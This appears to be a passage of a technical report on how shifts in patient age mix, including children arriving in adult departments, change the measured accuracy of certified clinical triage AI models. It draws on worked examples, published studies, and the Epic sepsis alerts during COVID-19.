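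They also warn that adjusting the positive predictive value for disease frequency corrects only part of the difference between two populations. In the worked example, urgent cases fell from 12.5% to 8.5% of patients. A hospital that combined the new frequency with the certified sensitivity and specificity would expect a positive predictive value of 40.9%, but the true value is 48.5% because specificity also rose.

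The best data on age in emergency triage come from nurses' ratings. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed 418,025 emergency stays at a Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019. The table counts level 1 or 2 on the index as a flag. A stay counts as urgent if the patient died in the hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours.

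| Age | Urgent | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–64 | 3.9% | 86.0% | 69.0% | 10.1% |
| 65–74 | 9.2% | 88.5% | 55.2% | 16.7% |
| 75–79 | 10.9% | 89.5% | 52.3% | 18.6% |
| 80 or older | 12.7% | 88.9% | 48.8% | 20.2% |

Sensitivity varies by less than 4 points across age bands, and specificity by 20. If the share of patients aged 80 or older doubled from 12% to 24% and the other bands shrank in proportion, the formulas applied to Nguyen's counts show that overall sensitivity would rise from 87.6% to 87.9% and specificity would fall from 64.1% to 62.1%. The nurses would therefore raise more false alarms but miss almost the same share of urgent patients. A software model's error rates could vary more or less with age than the nurses' did, and finding out requires its results by age band.

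The direction of the age effect also differs between tools. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, a study of another nurse-led method, reports lower specificity in older patients than in younger adults at all three hospitals, but the difference in sensitivity had no consistent direction. In *Triage in major incidents*, which covers tools for sorting injured people after a disaster, existing tools had sensitivities 5.8 to 14.6% lower in older people than in adults aged 16 to 64, and more over-triage. With those tools, a younger mix of patients would raise overall sensitivity. A hospital therefore cannot assume that one particular shift, toward younger or older patients, is the dangerous one.

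### When the age mix makes no difference

If a model's sensitivity and specificity are the same in every age band, a change in patients' ages does not change the overall figures. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses the term "prediction error modifiers" for characteristics that affect how large a model's errors are. A performance figure from the old population is wrong for the new one only when the frequency of these modifiers has changed. A hospital can therefore ignore a large change in age if age is not a modifier and the change does not alter the frequency of one.

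Sensitivity also stays the same if the newcomers include no urgent patients. Suppose news of an outbreak brings 1,000 worried but well young adults to the hospital, in addition to the 4,000 patients in the first table. Sensitivity is still 448 out of 500, because the urgent patients are the same people. The model wrongly flags only 50 of the 1,000 newcomers, so specificity rises to 89.5%, but those extra false positives lower the positive predictive value to 48.7%.

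Even if a model has the same sensitivity and specificity at every age, its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are urgent) drops when the new age mix contains a smaller proportion of urgent patients. A manufacturer that could show its model worked equally well at all ages could therefore promise stable sensitivity and specificity, but not a stable positive predictive value.

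Overall sensitivity is an average of the band sensitivities, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, which is 70% in the example. A hospital that knew the band figures could work out the worst case before an outbreak began.

### Recomputing the figures for new patients

With the results by age, a hospital can calculate what the test would have shown with its current mix of patients. It gives each test patient in band a the weight

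w(a) = new share of band a / old share of band a

In the example, the weights are 0.60/0.30 = 2 for patients aged 18–44, 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 for those aged 45–64, and 0.15/0.40 = 0.375 for the oldest. The hospital then repeats the original count, adding up weights instead of people. The weights for all urgent patients sum to 60 × 2 + 120 × 0.83 + 320 × 0.375 = 340, and those for the urgent patients the model flagged sum to 42 × 2 + 102 × 0.83 + 304 × 0.375 = 283. The new sensitivity is therefore 283/340, or 83.2%, as in the second table. The same weights give the new specificity and positive predictive value.

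The method is attractive in an outbreak because the hospital needs only the ages of its new patients. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) gives conditions under which one can estimate many performance measures from earlier patients whose outcomes are known and new patients whose outcomes are not yet known. The hospital could calculate these measures as soon as the ages change, long before it has enough confirmed outcomes to count the model's errors directly.

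*Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) applies such weights to chest X-ray models, but bases them on medical history. It uses patients' earlier discharge summaries to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray, then reweights a test set of 20,770 images to represent a population in which this history held no information about the finding. The models performed worse on the reweighted set, which suggests that they had relied partly on signs of the patients' history. The same arithmetic works for weights based on age.

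Wang and colleagues kept every estimated probability between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep a few patients with very large weights from dominating the result. They also note that every kind of patient in the new population must be present in the old one. If the test set includes nobody of a certain age, the hospital has no patients of that age to give a larger weight.

The usual obstacle to calculating error rates for a new age mix is that results by age band are not published. The FDA summary of Annalise Enterprise, for example, lists 23 pairs of sensitivity and specificity but none for an age band. For each threshold, a hospital would need four counts per age band: the number of urgent patients, the number of non-urgent patients, and how many of each the model flagged.

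### What the new figures cost in precision

Weighting does not create new patients. The 60 urgent young adults in the test set now count as 120, and any luck in the results for those 60 people counts double as well. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here the sums run over individual patients. For the urgent patients in the example, the formula gives 340² / (60 × 2² + 120 × 0.83² + 320 × 0.375²) = 115,600 / 368, or about 314. The 500 urgent test patients carry about as much information on the outbreak population as 314 patients drawn from it would. Multiplying all the weights by the same number makes no difference, as *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) notes, so the hospital can use any scale.

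The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was about ±2.7 points in the original test and would be ±4.1 points with 314 patients. The second figure is slightly optimistic because the formula assumes no correlation between the weights and the outcome, as *balance* (2023), which describes a software package for survey weighting, notes. In the example they are correlated, because the patients with the largest weights are also those whose results vary most. A direct calculation from the hits and misses in each band gives ±4.8 points. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) makes the general criticism that the formula does not depend on the quantity being estimated and can be only a loose approximation.

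A single effective sample size also doesn't show which age groups have little data. Young adults make up over a third of urgent patients in the outbreak, but the test set includes only 60 urgent young adults. The model caught 42 of them, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from the high fifties to about 80%. To estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points either way, the manufacturer would need about 320 urgent young adults. If only one in 20 young adults is urgent, it would have to collect data on about 6,500 young adults, more than the entire test set, unless it deliberately sought out urgent cases.

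Weighting by several characteristics at once usually reduces the effective sample size more than weighting by one. Nguyen weighted the 49,731 stays at age 80 or older to resemble younger patients in characteristics known before triage, and the effective sample size dropped to 10,389. A hospital database is still large enough to be useful after losing four-fifths of its information, but the same loss would leave a test set with a few hundred urgent patients too small to estimate error rates precisely.

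### When the disease also presents differently

Reweighting assumes that patients of a given age are the same as before. Suppose the outbreak disease causes few abnormal vital signs in young adults until late in the illness, so the model now catches 60% of urgent patients aged 18–44 (72 of 120) instead of 70% (84 of 120). Overall sensitivity is then 271/340, or 79.7%.

The reweighted figure is still 83.2% because the hospital calculated it from test patients who had other diseases and added only a list of ages. Neither different age weights nor a larger old test set would reveal the missing 3.5 points. This gap comes from concept shift, which the hospital can measure only with confirmed outcomes from its new patients.

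A change in the share of patients who are urgent can cause a similar error. If the disease instead doubled the urgent share among young adults, from 5% to 10%, and the model stayed as sensitive as before at every age, it would flag 367 of 460 urgent patients. That is a sensitivity of 79.8%, almost the same as in the previous case. Weighting by age would miss this change too, because it assumes that each age group keeps its old urgent share as well as its old sensitivity. A hospital that later found a sensitivity near 80% would need results by age to tell which change had occurred.

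*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides such losses between their causes by changing first the mix of patients and then the relation between their characteristics and the outcome. In the 60% case, this attributes 6.4 points of the loss to age and 3.5 to the new presentation. If the relation changes first, the presentation accounts for only 1.2 points and age for 8.7, because young adults were just 12% of urgent patients in the original mix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead measures the effect of the changed relation on a shared mix of patients. The total loss is 9.9 points under every method, but the split varies, so a statement that "most of the decline was due to age" is hard to interpret unless the method is given.

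Age bands can also be too coarse. Suppose half of the urgent patients aged 65 or over live in nursing homes, and the model catches 99% of them but only 91% of the rest, which averages to 95%. If nursing homes stop sending residents to hospital, sensitivity in the band drops to 91% and overall sensitivity to 81.8%, and again the age weights don't change. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) shows mathematically that the covariate shift assumption can hold for a detailed description of patients and fail for a simplified one. A hospital could add place of residence to the weights, but this would make the estimates even less precise.

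The effect of age may also depend on how patients arrive. Nguyen found that nurses' triage levels ranked patients aged 80 or older less well than younger ones, but the gap in AUROC was 0.016 among ambulance arrivals and 0.084 among walk-ins. An outbreak that changes how patients arrive, as COVID-19 did in Korea, could therefore change both the age mix and the size of the age effect.

Simulations with real hospital data suggest that these limits matter. In *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022) used 112,972 encounters at four hospitals to compare a sepsis model trained on data from before July 2020 with one they kept retraining. By the end, the old model had an AUROC of 0.811 and the retrained one 0.868. Sepsis had become much more common, but the distributions of the most important inputs, including age, had mostly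 changed little, so reweighting by age would probably have shown nothing. Some of the gap may be due to the retrained model having learned from more data, and the researchers worked for a company that makes such models.

A change in patients' ages can still be a useful warning of other changes. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues that shifts in measured characteristics can help predict the size of unmeasured shifts. If a hospital's patients suddenly become much younger, it has reason to suspect that they differ in other ways too, and to treat the reweighted sensitivity as provisional.

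### AUROC and calibration

The AUROC does not average over age bands in the same way, because it compares pairs of patients and the two can come from different bands. Let U(a) be the share of urgent patients who are in band a, V(b) the share of non-urgent patients who are in band b, and A(a, b) the probability that the model scores an urgent patient from band a above a non-urgent one from band b. Then

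AUROC = Σ Σ U(a) V(b) A(a, b)

with one sum over a and the other over b. Even if the model ranks patients of the same age equally well in all bands, the pairs of different ages can move the total.

The worked example has no scores, but a flag can serve as a score with two values if ties count as half. The AUROC is then 0.825 among patients aged 18–44 and 0.875 in each of the other bands, but 0.888 over the whole test set. The overall figure is higher than in any band because the test set contains many pairs of an urgent old patient and a non-urgent young one, which the model ranks best, with a value of 0.95. The outbreak mix has fewer urgent old patients, and the AUROC drops to 0.875. The drop is small even though sensitivity falls by more than 6 points, because a gain in specificity offsets much of the loss. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would therefore see little sign of the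 fall in sensitivity.

*Model-Based ROC Curve* explains that the AUROC depends on both the mix of patients and the validity of the model, so a difference between two samples can come from either. A lower AUROC therefore does not by itself mean that the model has stopped working. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, the AUROC of four scores based on vital signs fell with age, while that of a fifth rose and overtook the others above the age of 94. An influx of very old patients could therefore lower the AUROC of one score and raise that of another.

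Calibration depends on how often patients with given characteristics turn out to be urgent. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) works out when calibration and AUROC should each stay the same. If a model predicts an outcome from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and existing diseases, a change in the mix of causes leaves a perfectly calibrated model calibrated but can change its AUROC. If a model infers a disease from its effects, such as abnormalities on a scan, a change in how common the disease is leaves the AUROC the same but disrupts calibration.

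Age complicates this division because it affects both the chance of many diseases and the appearance of a chest X-ray. For an image model, it is therefore a common cause of the input and the outcome, and in van Amsterdam's framework neither discrimination nor calibration can then be relied on to stay stable. He tested the theory on 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models, and the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for models that predict future outcomes as for diagnostic ones. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, and the data contained no usable figures on calibration.

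The guarantee for models of the first kind also requires calibration at every age, not just on average. Suppose the invented model predicts average risks of 9, 10 and 17% in the three age bands, where the true urgent shares are 5, 10 and 20%. In the test set the errors cancel, and the predicted and true averages are both 12.5%. In the outbreak mix the model predicts an average of 10.45%, but only 8.5% of patients are urgent. The errors within each band are the same as before certification, but a test that checked only the overall average would have missed them.

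Triage levels that don't adjust enough for age can have the same weakness. In Nguyen's data, 28.4% of patients aged 18–64 at level 1 died or went to intensive care within a day, compared with 46.7% of those aged 80 or older. At level 3, which usually means a long wait, the risk in the older group was 3.5 times as high. A hospital that had judged safe waiting times at level 3 from mostly younger patients would underestimate the danger if its waiting room filled with people in their eighties.

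## Patients younger or older than those in the certification test

A hospital can recompute certified error rates for a new age mix only if the certification test included patients from every age band it now treats, because a band with no test patients has no measured error rate to reweight.

The hospital can still put limits on the model's overall sensitivity. Suppose the model catches 90% of urgent adults, its certification test included no children, and children now make up a tenth of urgent patients. Adults contribute 0.9 × 90%, or 81 percentage points, and children add between 0 and 10, so overall sensitivity is between 81% and 91%. Based on the test alone, sensitivity among children could be anything from 0 to 100%.

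An age band with very few test patients is little more informative than an empty one. *Generalisability of an adult-trained AI model to paediatric coeliac disease diagnosis* (Jaeckle, Gillett and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for detecting coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten, in bowel biopsies. The adult data covered 8,421 patients, but only 64 were in their nineties and only one of those had the disease, so the sensitivity measured in that age group can only be 0% or 100%. Even if a test set has five urgent patients in an age band and a triage model flags all five, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 48% to 100%.

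The software still returns a score for a patient unlike any in its training data by applying patterns it learned from other patients. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (Shin, Son and colleagues, 2022) shows a normal chest X-ray of a 4-month-old girl. A program developed for adults gave it an abnormality score of 88%. The program had marked her thymus, an immune organ that is large in infants and shrinks with age, as a nodule and an area of diseased lung.

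A model whose certification test excluded children may still work well on them if its training data included them, but a hospital would have no measurements to confirm this.

### What is normal in a small child

A severity score based on adult ranges could flag many healthy babies and miss some very ill ones. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is ordinary in a young infant but a warning sign in an adult, while a rate of 70 is normal in an adult but dangerously slow in a newborn. Including age as an input does not prevent these errors if the model was not trained on data showing how heart rate relates to risk in infants.

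Chest X-rays also differ with age. An infant's lungs look more triangular than an adult's, the diaphragm is higher and the heart takes up more of the chest (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*). Small children move and do not hold their breath on request, which makes healthy lungs look hazier. According to Shin and colleagues, a normal heart is less than half as wide as the chest in adults but up to 60% as wide in newborns. A program that applies the adult limit will report enlarged hearts in healthy babies.

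The vertebrae of growing children are often slightly wedge-shaped, and software can mistake this for a compression fracture, one of the five findings that Annalise Enterprise looks for.

These differences shrink as patients get older. Laborie and colleagues describe a program that outlines the lungs to set the area where later steps look for disease. Its overlap with the correct outline was 95% in adults, 94% at ages 11 to 17, 83% at ages 2 to 10, and 37% in children under 2. If the outline is this inaccurate, the later steps search the wrong part of the image.

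### How many devices cover children, and how many makers tested them

Two studies report different shares of FDA-authorised AI devices meant for children. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives 4.4% for FDA's list up to November 2024. *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Brewster, Nagy and colleagues, 2024) gives 17.0% for the list up to March 2024, when the total number of devices was similar. Most of the gap comes from labels that say "all ages" or mention adults and children without giving specific ages. Zapotoczny and colleagues put the 102 devices with such labels in a separate category. Counting them as devices for children raises the share from 4.4% to 15.1%.

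| What is counted | Devices | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label gives specific ages from 0 to 17 | 42 | 952 | 4.4% |
| The same, plus "all ages" and similar wording | 144 | 952 | 15.1% |
| FDA documents explicitly mention approval for under-18s | 149 | 876 | 17.0% |
| FDA documents report validation data that included children | 40 | 876 | 4.6% |

The small remaining difference probably reflects how each team read ambiguous wording. For devices, FDA counts patients as paediatric until they turn 22, which is probably why Annalise Enterprise has a minimum age of 22. By this definition, 116 devices have paediatric indications, but 74 of them are for people aged 18 or older.

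A device labelled for children may not have been tested on them. Brewster and colleagues counted 149 devices labelled for children. Of these, 28 had reported validation data that included children, 22 had been validated only on adults, and the documents for the other 99 did not include this information. The 28 make up 19% of the devices labelled for children but only 3% of all 876 devices. Another 12 devices, authorised only for adults, had some children in their validation data, so the last row of the table gives 40.

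Zapotoczny and colleagues found 565 devices whose indications do not mention age. They point out that US labelling rules for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age. Both counts cover all kinds of AI devices, including CT scanners and image-processing software, so the shares for triage models alone could differ.

### Adult software on children's X-rays

Lunit INSIGHT, a CE-marked Korean program intended for patients aged 19 or older, marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. A triage product could use the same findings to reorder a radiologist's list. Shin and colleagues tested the program on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged 18 or under, taken at a Korean hospital between March and May 2021, and compared its results with a paediatric radiologist's reading.

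| X-rays included | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All children, all eight findings | 2,273 | 67.2% | 91.1% | 57.7% |
| All children, without enlarged heart | 2,273 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 65.8% |
| Over 2 years old, without enlarged heart | 1,514 | 86.4% | 97.9% | 79.7% |

Leaving out enlarged hearts slightly lowered sensitivity, so the rise to 86.4% came entirely from leaving out the youngest children. Calculated from the published percentages, sensitivity was about 53% in children aged 2 or under. These children made up a third of the sample but about four-fifths of the wrong results. In the older children, overall accuracy was 96.9%, close to the 97 to 99% that Lunit reports for adults.

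The true figures may be somewhat worse, because the radiologist saw the software's output before deciding and may sometimes have deferred to it.

Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, also report favourable results for Lunit's program on 958 consecutive X-rays of children aged 2 to 14. The team included Lunit staff. The results are consistent with those of Shin and colleagues, who found that the program did worst on infants, an age group this study left out.

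*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Hua, Heller and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of age on false alarms. The researchers trained models to recognise an enlarged heart, using four collections of mostly adult X-rays, and set each model's threshold on adults. They then ran the models on healthy children aged 10 or under from a hospital in Vietnam. None of these children had an enlarged heart, so every flag was false. The false positive rate rose steadily as age fell, whichever collection the model was trained on (correlation with age −0.93). Adjusting the images for differences in contrast did not remove the problem. The correlation measures how regular the trend was, not how many healthy babies a hospital should expect to see flagged.

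Hua and colleagues also suggest that so many models have this weakness because public imaging collections include few children. In the collections that recorded enough age information, children were just under 1% of patients.

The broadest evidence comes from Laborie and colleagues, who screened 5,642 abstracts and found 20 studies that tested software made for adults, unmodified, on children's images. In 18 of them, the software performed worse than it did in adults. Performance dropped most in detecting lung nodules on CT, where sensitivity was 68 to 100% in adults and 26 to 68% in children. The lowest sensitivities were in patients aged 12 to 18, so a hospital cannot assume that the software will work on teenagers because their chests look nearly adult.

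One of the nodule studies compared a deep learning program with an older design. The deep learning program was more sensitive in adults (95.5% against 83.9%) but less sensitive in children (53.1% against 68.4%). A hospital that chose between them using the adult results would have bought the program that was less sensitive in children.

Age only partly explains these drops. The children's nodules in that study averaged 5.4 mm across and the adults' 11.0 mm, and small nodules are harder to find at any age. Most imaging models also lose some accuracy when used at a new hospital, even with patients of the same age. Few of the studies can separate these effects. The steep decline below age 2 within single hospitals, as in the Lunit study, is stronger evidence that age itself matters.

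Jaeckle and colleagues' coeliac disease model is a counterexample. Its AUROC was 98.8% in 708 children from two hospitals that had supplied no training data, compared with 99.1% in adults. The signs of the disease under a microscope are apparently much the same in children and adults. However, sensitivity was lower in children, at 80.2% compared with 89.3% in adults, and the test included no infants.

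### The 19% figure for tuberculosis

Some triage programs score chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, and health workers use the score to decide who needs a laboratory test. The World Health Organization endorses such software for adults but does not currently recommend it for children (Min, 2026, *Evaluation of AI-based computer-aided detection for chest X-ray interpretation*).

In *Accuracy of CAD4TB (Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis) on paediatric chest radiographs*, Edem, Nkereuwem and colleagues (2024) ran version 7 of CAD4TB, a Dutch program, on X-rays of 724 Gambian children under 15 with suspected tuberculosis. Laboratory tests had confirmed the disease in 58. At the manufacturer's threshold of 60 out of 100, the program flagged 11 of the 58, a sensitivity of 19% (95% confidence interval 11 to 31%), with a specificity of 99%. Sensitivity was 5% in children under 5 and 27%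 in older ones, though both estimates are based on few cases. The 19% figure has become a common warning, and AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* repeats it from a recent review.

The 19% sensitivity depends on which children are counted as ill. Children with tuberculosis often carry few bacteria, so laboratory tests miss many cases. Edem and colleagues therefore also used latent class analysis, which treats each child's true condition as unknown and estimates it from how often the tests agree. It estimated the program's sensitivity at 43% or 50%, depending on whether the two laboratory tests tend to fail in the same children. The program's sensitivity may therefore be much higher than 19%, but even at 50% it would miss half the cases.

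The program was better at ranking the children than at flagging them. The AUROC was 0.70 overall, and no lower in the under-fives than in older children. A threshold of 46 would have caught about half of the confirmed cases and flagged fewer than a quarter of the children who probably did not have tuberculosis, three-quarters of whom scored 40 or less. Much of the failure came from applying a threshold of 60 to patients who scored lower.

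### What a separate threshold for children can repair

If a model gives children lower scores than adults but still ranks sick children above healthy ones, a lower threshold for children will recover much of the lost sensitivity. Jaeckle and colleagues' results fit this pattern, with ranking almost unchanged and sensitivity down 9 points at the same threshold. If the model can't distinguish sick children from healthy ones, as with the infant's thymus, changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms.

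Lunit's program has both problems to some degree. Laborie and colleagues report a later study from the same Korean hospital, in which researchers lowered the program's threshold from the usual 15% to 11% for pneumothorax, 14% for consolidation and 6% for fluid around the lung. Among the youngest children, sensitivity for pneumothorax rose only from 50% to 60%. It had been 98.5% in Shin and colleagues' earlier sample of all ages. Probably few of the pneumothoraces in that sample were in infants, so the overall figure would not have shown low sensitivity in that group.

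When a program detects more cases, it can be hard to tell whether the model is better or its threshold is just lower. One example is a version of another tuberculosis program, qXR, which its Indian developer, Qure.ai, trained and optimised for children. *Validation of a Paediatric-Optimized Computer-Aided Detection System for Tuberculosis* describes a test on 932 Gambian children, again judged by laboratory results. Sensitivity was 54% and specificity 82%, against 19% and 99% for CAD4TB. But the AUROC was 0.68, no higher than CAD4TB's 0.70, so the extra cases came with many more false positives. Min compared the same version with expert radiologists in 665 children under 10 and found an AUROC of 0.76, ranging from 0.68 in Guinea to 0.87 in Uganda. She concludes that it is not yet ready for clinical use.

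Retraining a model on children's data can improve how well it ranks children by likelihood of disease. In *Optimising computer aided detection to identify intra-thoracic tuberculosis on chest x-ray*, CAD4TB had an AUROC of 0.58 in South African children under 13, barely better than guessing. After further training on children's X-rays, its AUROC was 0.72, although the test set had only 80 images.

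Either remedy requires data from children whose diagnosis is already known. The team that adjusted Lunit's thresholds used 2,630 children's X-rays to choose the new thresholds and another 4,727 to test them. A general hospital that starts receiving children in the second week of an outbreak will not have a comparable set of diagnosed cases.

### The very old

Very old patients usually fall within the intended use, and the test set often includes a few of them. The public summary of Annalise Enterprise omits the number of test patients over 90. If they made up 3% of the 3,252 cases, there would be about 98 of them. If one in 20 of those had a given finding, the sensitivity at that age would be estimated from about five people.

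Old age also changes what the model's inputs mean. Many older people with a serious infection have little or no fever, and drugs such as beta-blockers can keep the heart rate down in someone who is very ill. In Nguyen's Boston data, nurses' triage levels ranked patients over 80 less accurately than younger ones.

In their X-ray experiment on enlarged hearts, Hua and colleagues found no consistent relation between age and false positives among healthy adults, in contrast to the steep trend in children. This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment covered one finding in people without disease, so it does not show whether a model misses more urgent cases at 90 than at 60.

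### When children arrive in an adult department

A surge of respiratory illness can fill children's wards and send young patients to departments that normally treat adults. If a triage model there is intended for patients 22 or older, using it on a 3-year-old is off-label, meaning outside the purpose the manufacturer stated. In the United States, a doctor may generally use a legally marketed device off-label for a patient, although the manufacturer may not promote it for that purpose. The certificate remains valid for adults but is not evidence that the model works for the child, so the hospital has to judge for itself whether the software is good enough.

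Off-label status is a poor guide to risk. A 20-year-old is also outside the intended use of Annalise Enterprise, but has an adult chest. A 3-year-old may be within the intended use of a device whose label does not mention age, or of one of the 22 devices that were labelled for children but validated only on adults. A hospital preparing for a surge should therefore ask the manufacturer how many urgent patients the test set had in each age band, since this will not be on the label.

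Off-label use normally begins with a doctor's decision, but triage software can run automatically on every image a scanner sends. Lunit's program returned scores for newborns, although it is intended for patients aged 19 and older. Unless someone has set an age filter, a hospital could begin using a model on children without anyone deciding to.

According to Laborie and colleagues, the American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, publicly warned in 2022 that adult triage tools could give important findings in children a lower priority and so delay their treatment. Laborie and colleagues searched for published studies of adult triage tools on children's images and found none, so the warning is based on how the tools work and on the poor results of related software.

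A child's X-ray can be delayed even if the software never analyses it. If a radiologist spends five minutes on each study and four are ahead of the child's, the child waits 20 minutes. If the software then moves three adults' studies from behind the child's to the top of the list, the wait becomes 35 minutes. An age filter prevents false results in children but not this delay, because the software cannot move their studies up the list. A hospital that expects children during a surge can give them a separate list or have a clinician set the priority of their images by hand.

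## What happened to deployed models during COVID-19

The best-known failure of a hospital prediction model in an outbreak was a sepsis alert that the University of Michigan switched off in April 2020. Two other cases that researchers often cite, from Southampton and Munich, involve research models that no hospital was using on patients. All three cases concern the first wave of COVID-19, and Epic has since replaced the model Michigan used.

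### The alert that Michigan switched off

Michigan's alert came from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee for clinical AI, says the alert appeared at a score of 6. With a threshold that low, a modest general rise in scores could push many more patients over it.

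Nurses noticed the problem first and reported that alerts had risen to levels that, as Singh puts it, "felt untenable". The committee switched the alerts off between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

The published explanations of what went wrong differ slightly. In a 2021 letter, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues attribute "spurious alerting" to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, but in the next sentence they give a different cause, a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Four months later, Singh and another group of co-authors wrote more cautiously that a change in the mix of cases "could have" caused the increase in alerts. Neither publication gives the patients' ages, counts the wrong alerts, or reports whether the hospital later switched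 the alerts back on.

The committee could justify its decision without those numbers, because alerts stop being useful when nurses get more than they can answer, whether or not the alerts are correct. But "spurious" is a claim about accuracy, and the letter includes no measurements to support it. The letter's corresponding author, Suchi Saria, lists her affiliation as Bayesian Health, which sells a competing sepsis tool.

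### Alerts at 24 hospitals

In the more cautious publication, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the Epic model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the weeks by each system's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day, using a threshold of 6. The table gives daily averages for some weeks.

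| Week | Inpatients | Alerts a day | Share with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The often-quoted result is that alerts rose 43% while the number of inpatients fell 35% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it. In the first week after the first case, the number of alerts had not risen, and the share of inpatients with alerts went up only because hospitals were emptying their beds. After the second week, the number of inpatients hardly changed, but alerts rose by 44%.

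The drop in patient numbers can explain only part of the increase in the alert rate. Even if none of the patients missing by the third week would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%, not 21%. There were also 410 more alerts a day than before, so more of the hospitalized patients must have had high scores.

A sepsis model that stayed accurate should have raised more alerts during the first wave, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the patients who took those beds were much sicker. Wong and colleagues note that more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in that wave went to intensive care or died.

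The invented example below starts with 10,000 inpatients and a model with 60% sensitivity and 94% specificity. Two very different changes then produce the same number of alerts.

| | Inpatients | With sepsis | Correct alerts | False alerts | Total alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 600 | 360 | 564 | 924 | 39% |
| Sicker patients, same accuracy | 6,500 | 1,800 | 1,080 | 282 | 1,362 | 79% |
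| Less sepsis, worse specificity | 6,500 | 400 | 240 | 1,122 | 1,362 | 18% |

In the second row, sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but a larger share of alerts are correct. In the third, specificity has dropped to 82% and more than four alerts in five are false. A hospital that counts only alerts cannot tell these situations apart, because it also needs to know which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the model's accuracy.

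Even that information would not have settled which alerts were correct in spring 2020. A patient whose lungs are failing from COVID-19 has a life-threatening response to an infection, so a sepsis alert could be correct under a general definition of sepsis. It could still be useless to a nurse whose instructions assume a bacterial infection. The letter's "spurious" alerts may have included many such alerts.

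The larger of the 24 hospitals generally saw the increase, while the smaller ones varied more. A hospital therefore could not have relied on another's experience to predict its own alert load.

### What became of the Epic model

The model was already performing poorly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan and reported the AUROC of 0.63. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), the hospitalisations ran from December 2018 to October 2019 and calibration was also poor. Because these hospitalisations predate COVID-19, the low AUROC is not evidence that the outbreak made the model less accurate.

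Part of the weakness came from how Epic defined sepsis during development. Michigan Medicine reports that the company identified cases from billing records and set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way may partly detect that doctors are already worried. In spring 2020 doctors were ordering tests and antibiotics for many patients with a new disease, and this alone could have raised scores, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

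Sepsis models can also become less accurate without an outbreak. In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues built imitations of Epic's model from its published list of inputs, trained them on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010, and tested them on patients up to 2019. The AUROC of a neural network fell from 0.729 to 0.525, largely because the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes in 2015. The AUROC of a logistic regression fell from 0.706 to 0.626, and a version without the diagnosis codes fell about as much, from 0.715 to 0.633. The regression results are more relevant here because the first version of Epic's model was also a regression. A comparison of accuracy before and during an outbreak should therefore allow for some decline that would have happened anyway.

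Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with fixed coefficients, while the second is a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own patients, with age among its inputs. Two hospitals using version 2 therefore have different models, and one test set could not show how well both perform.

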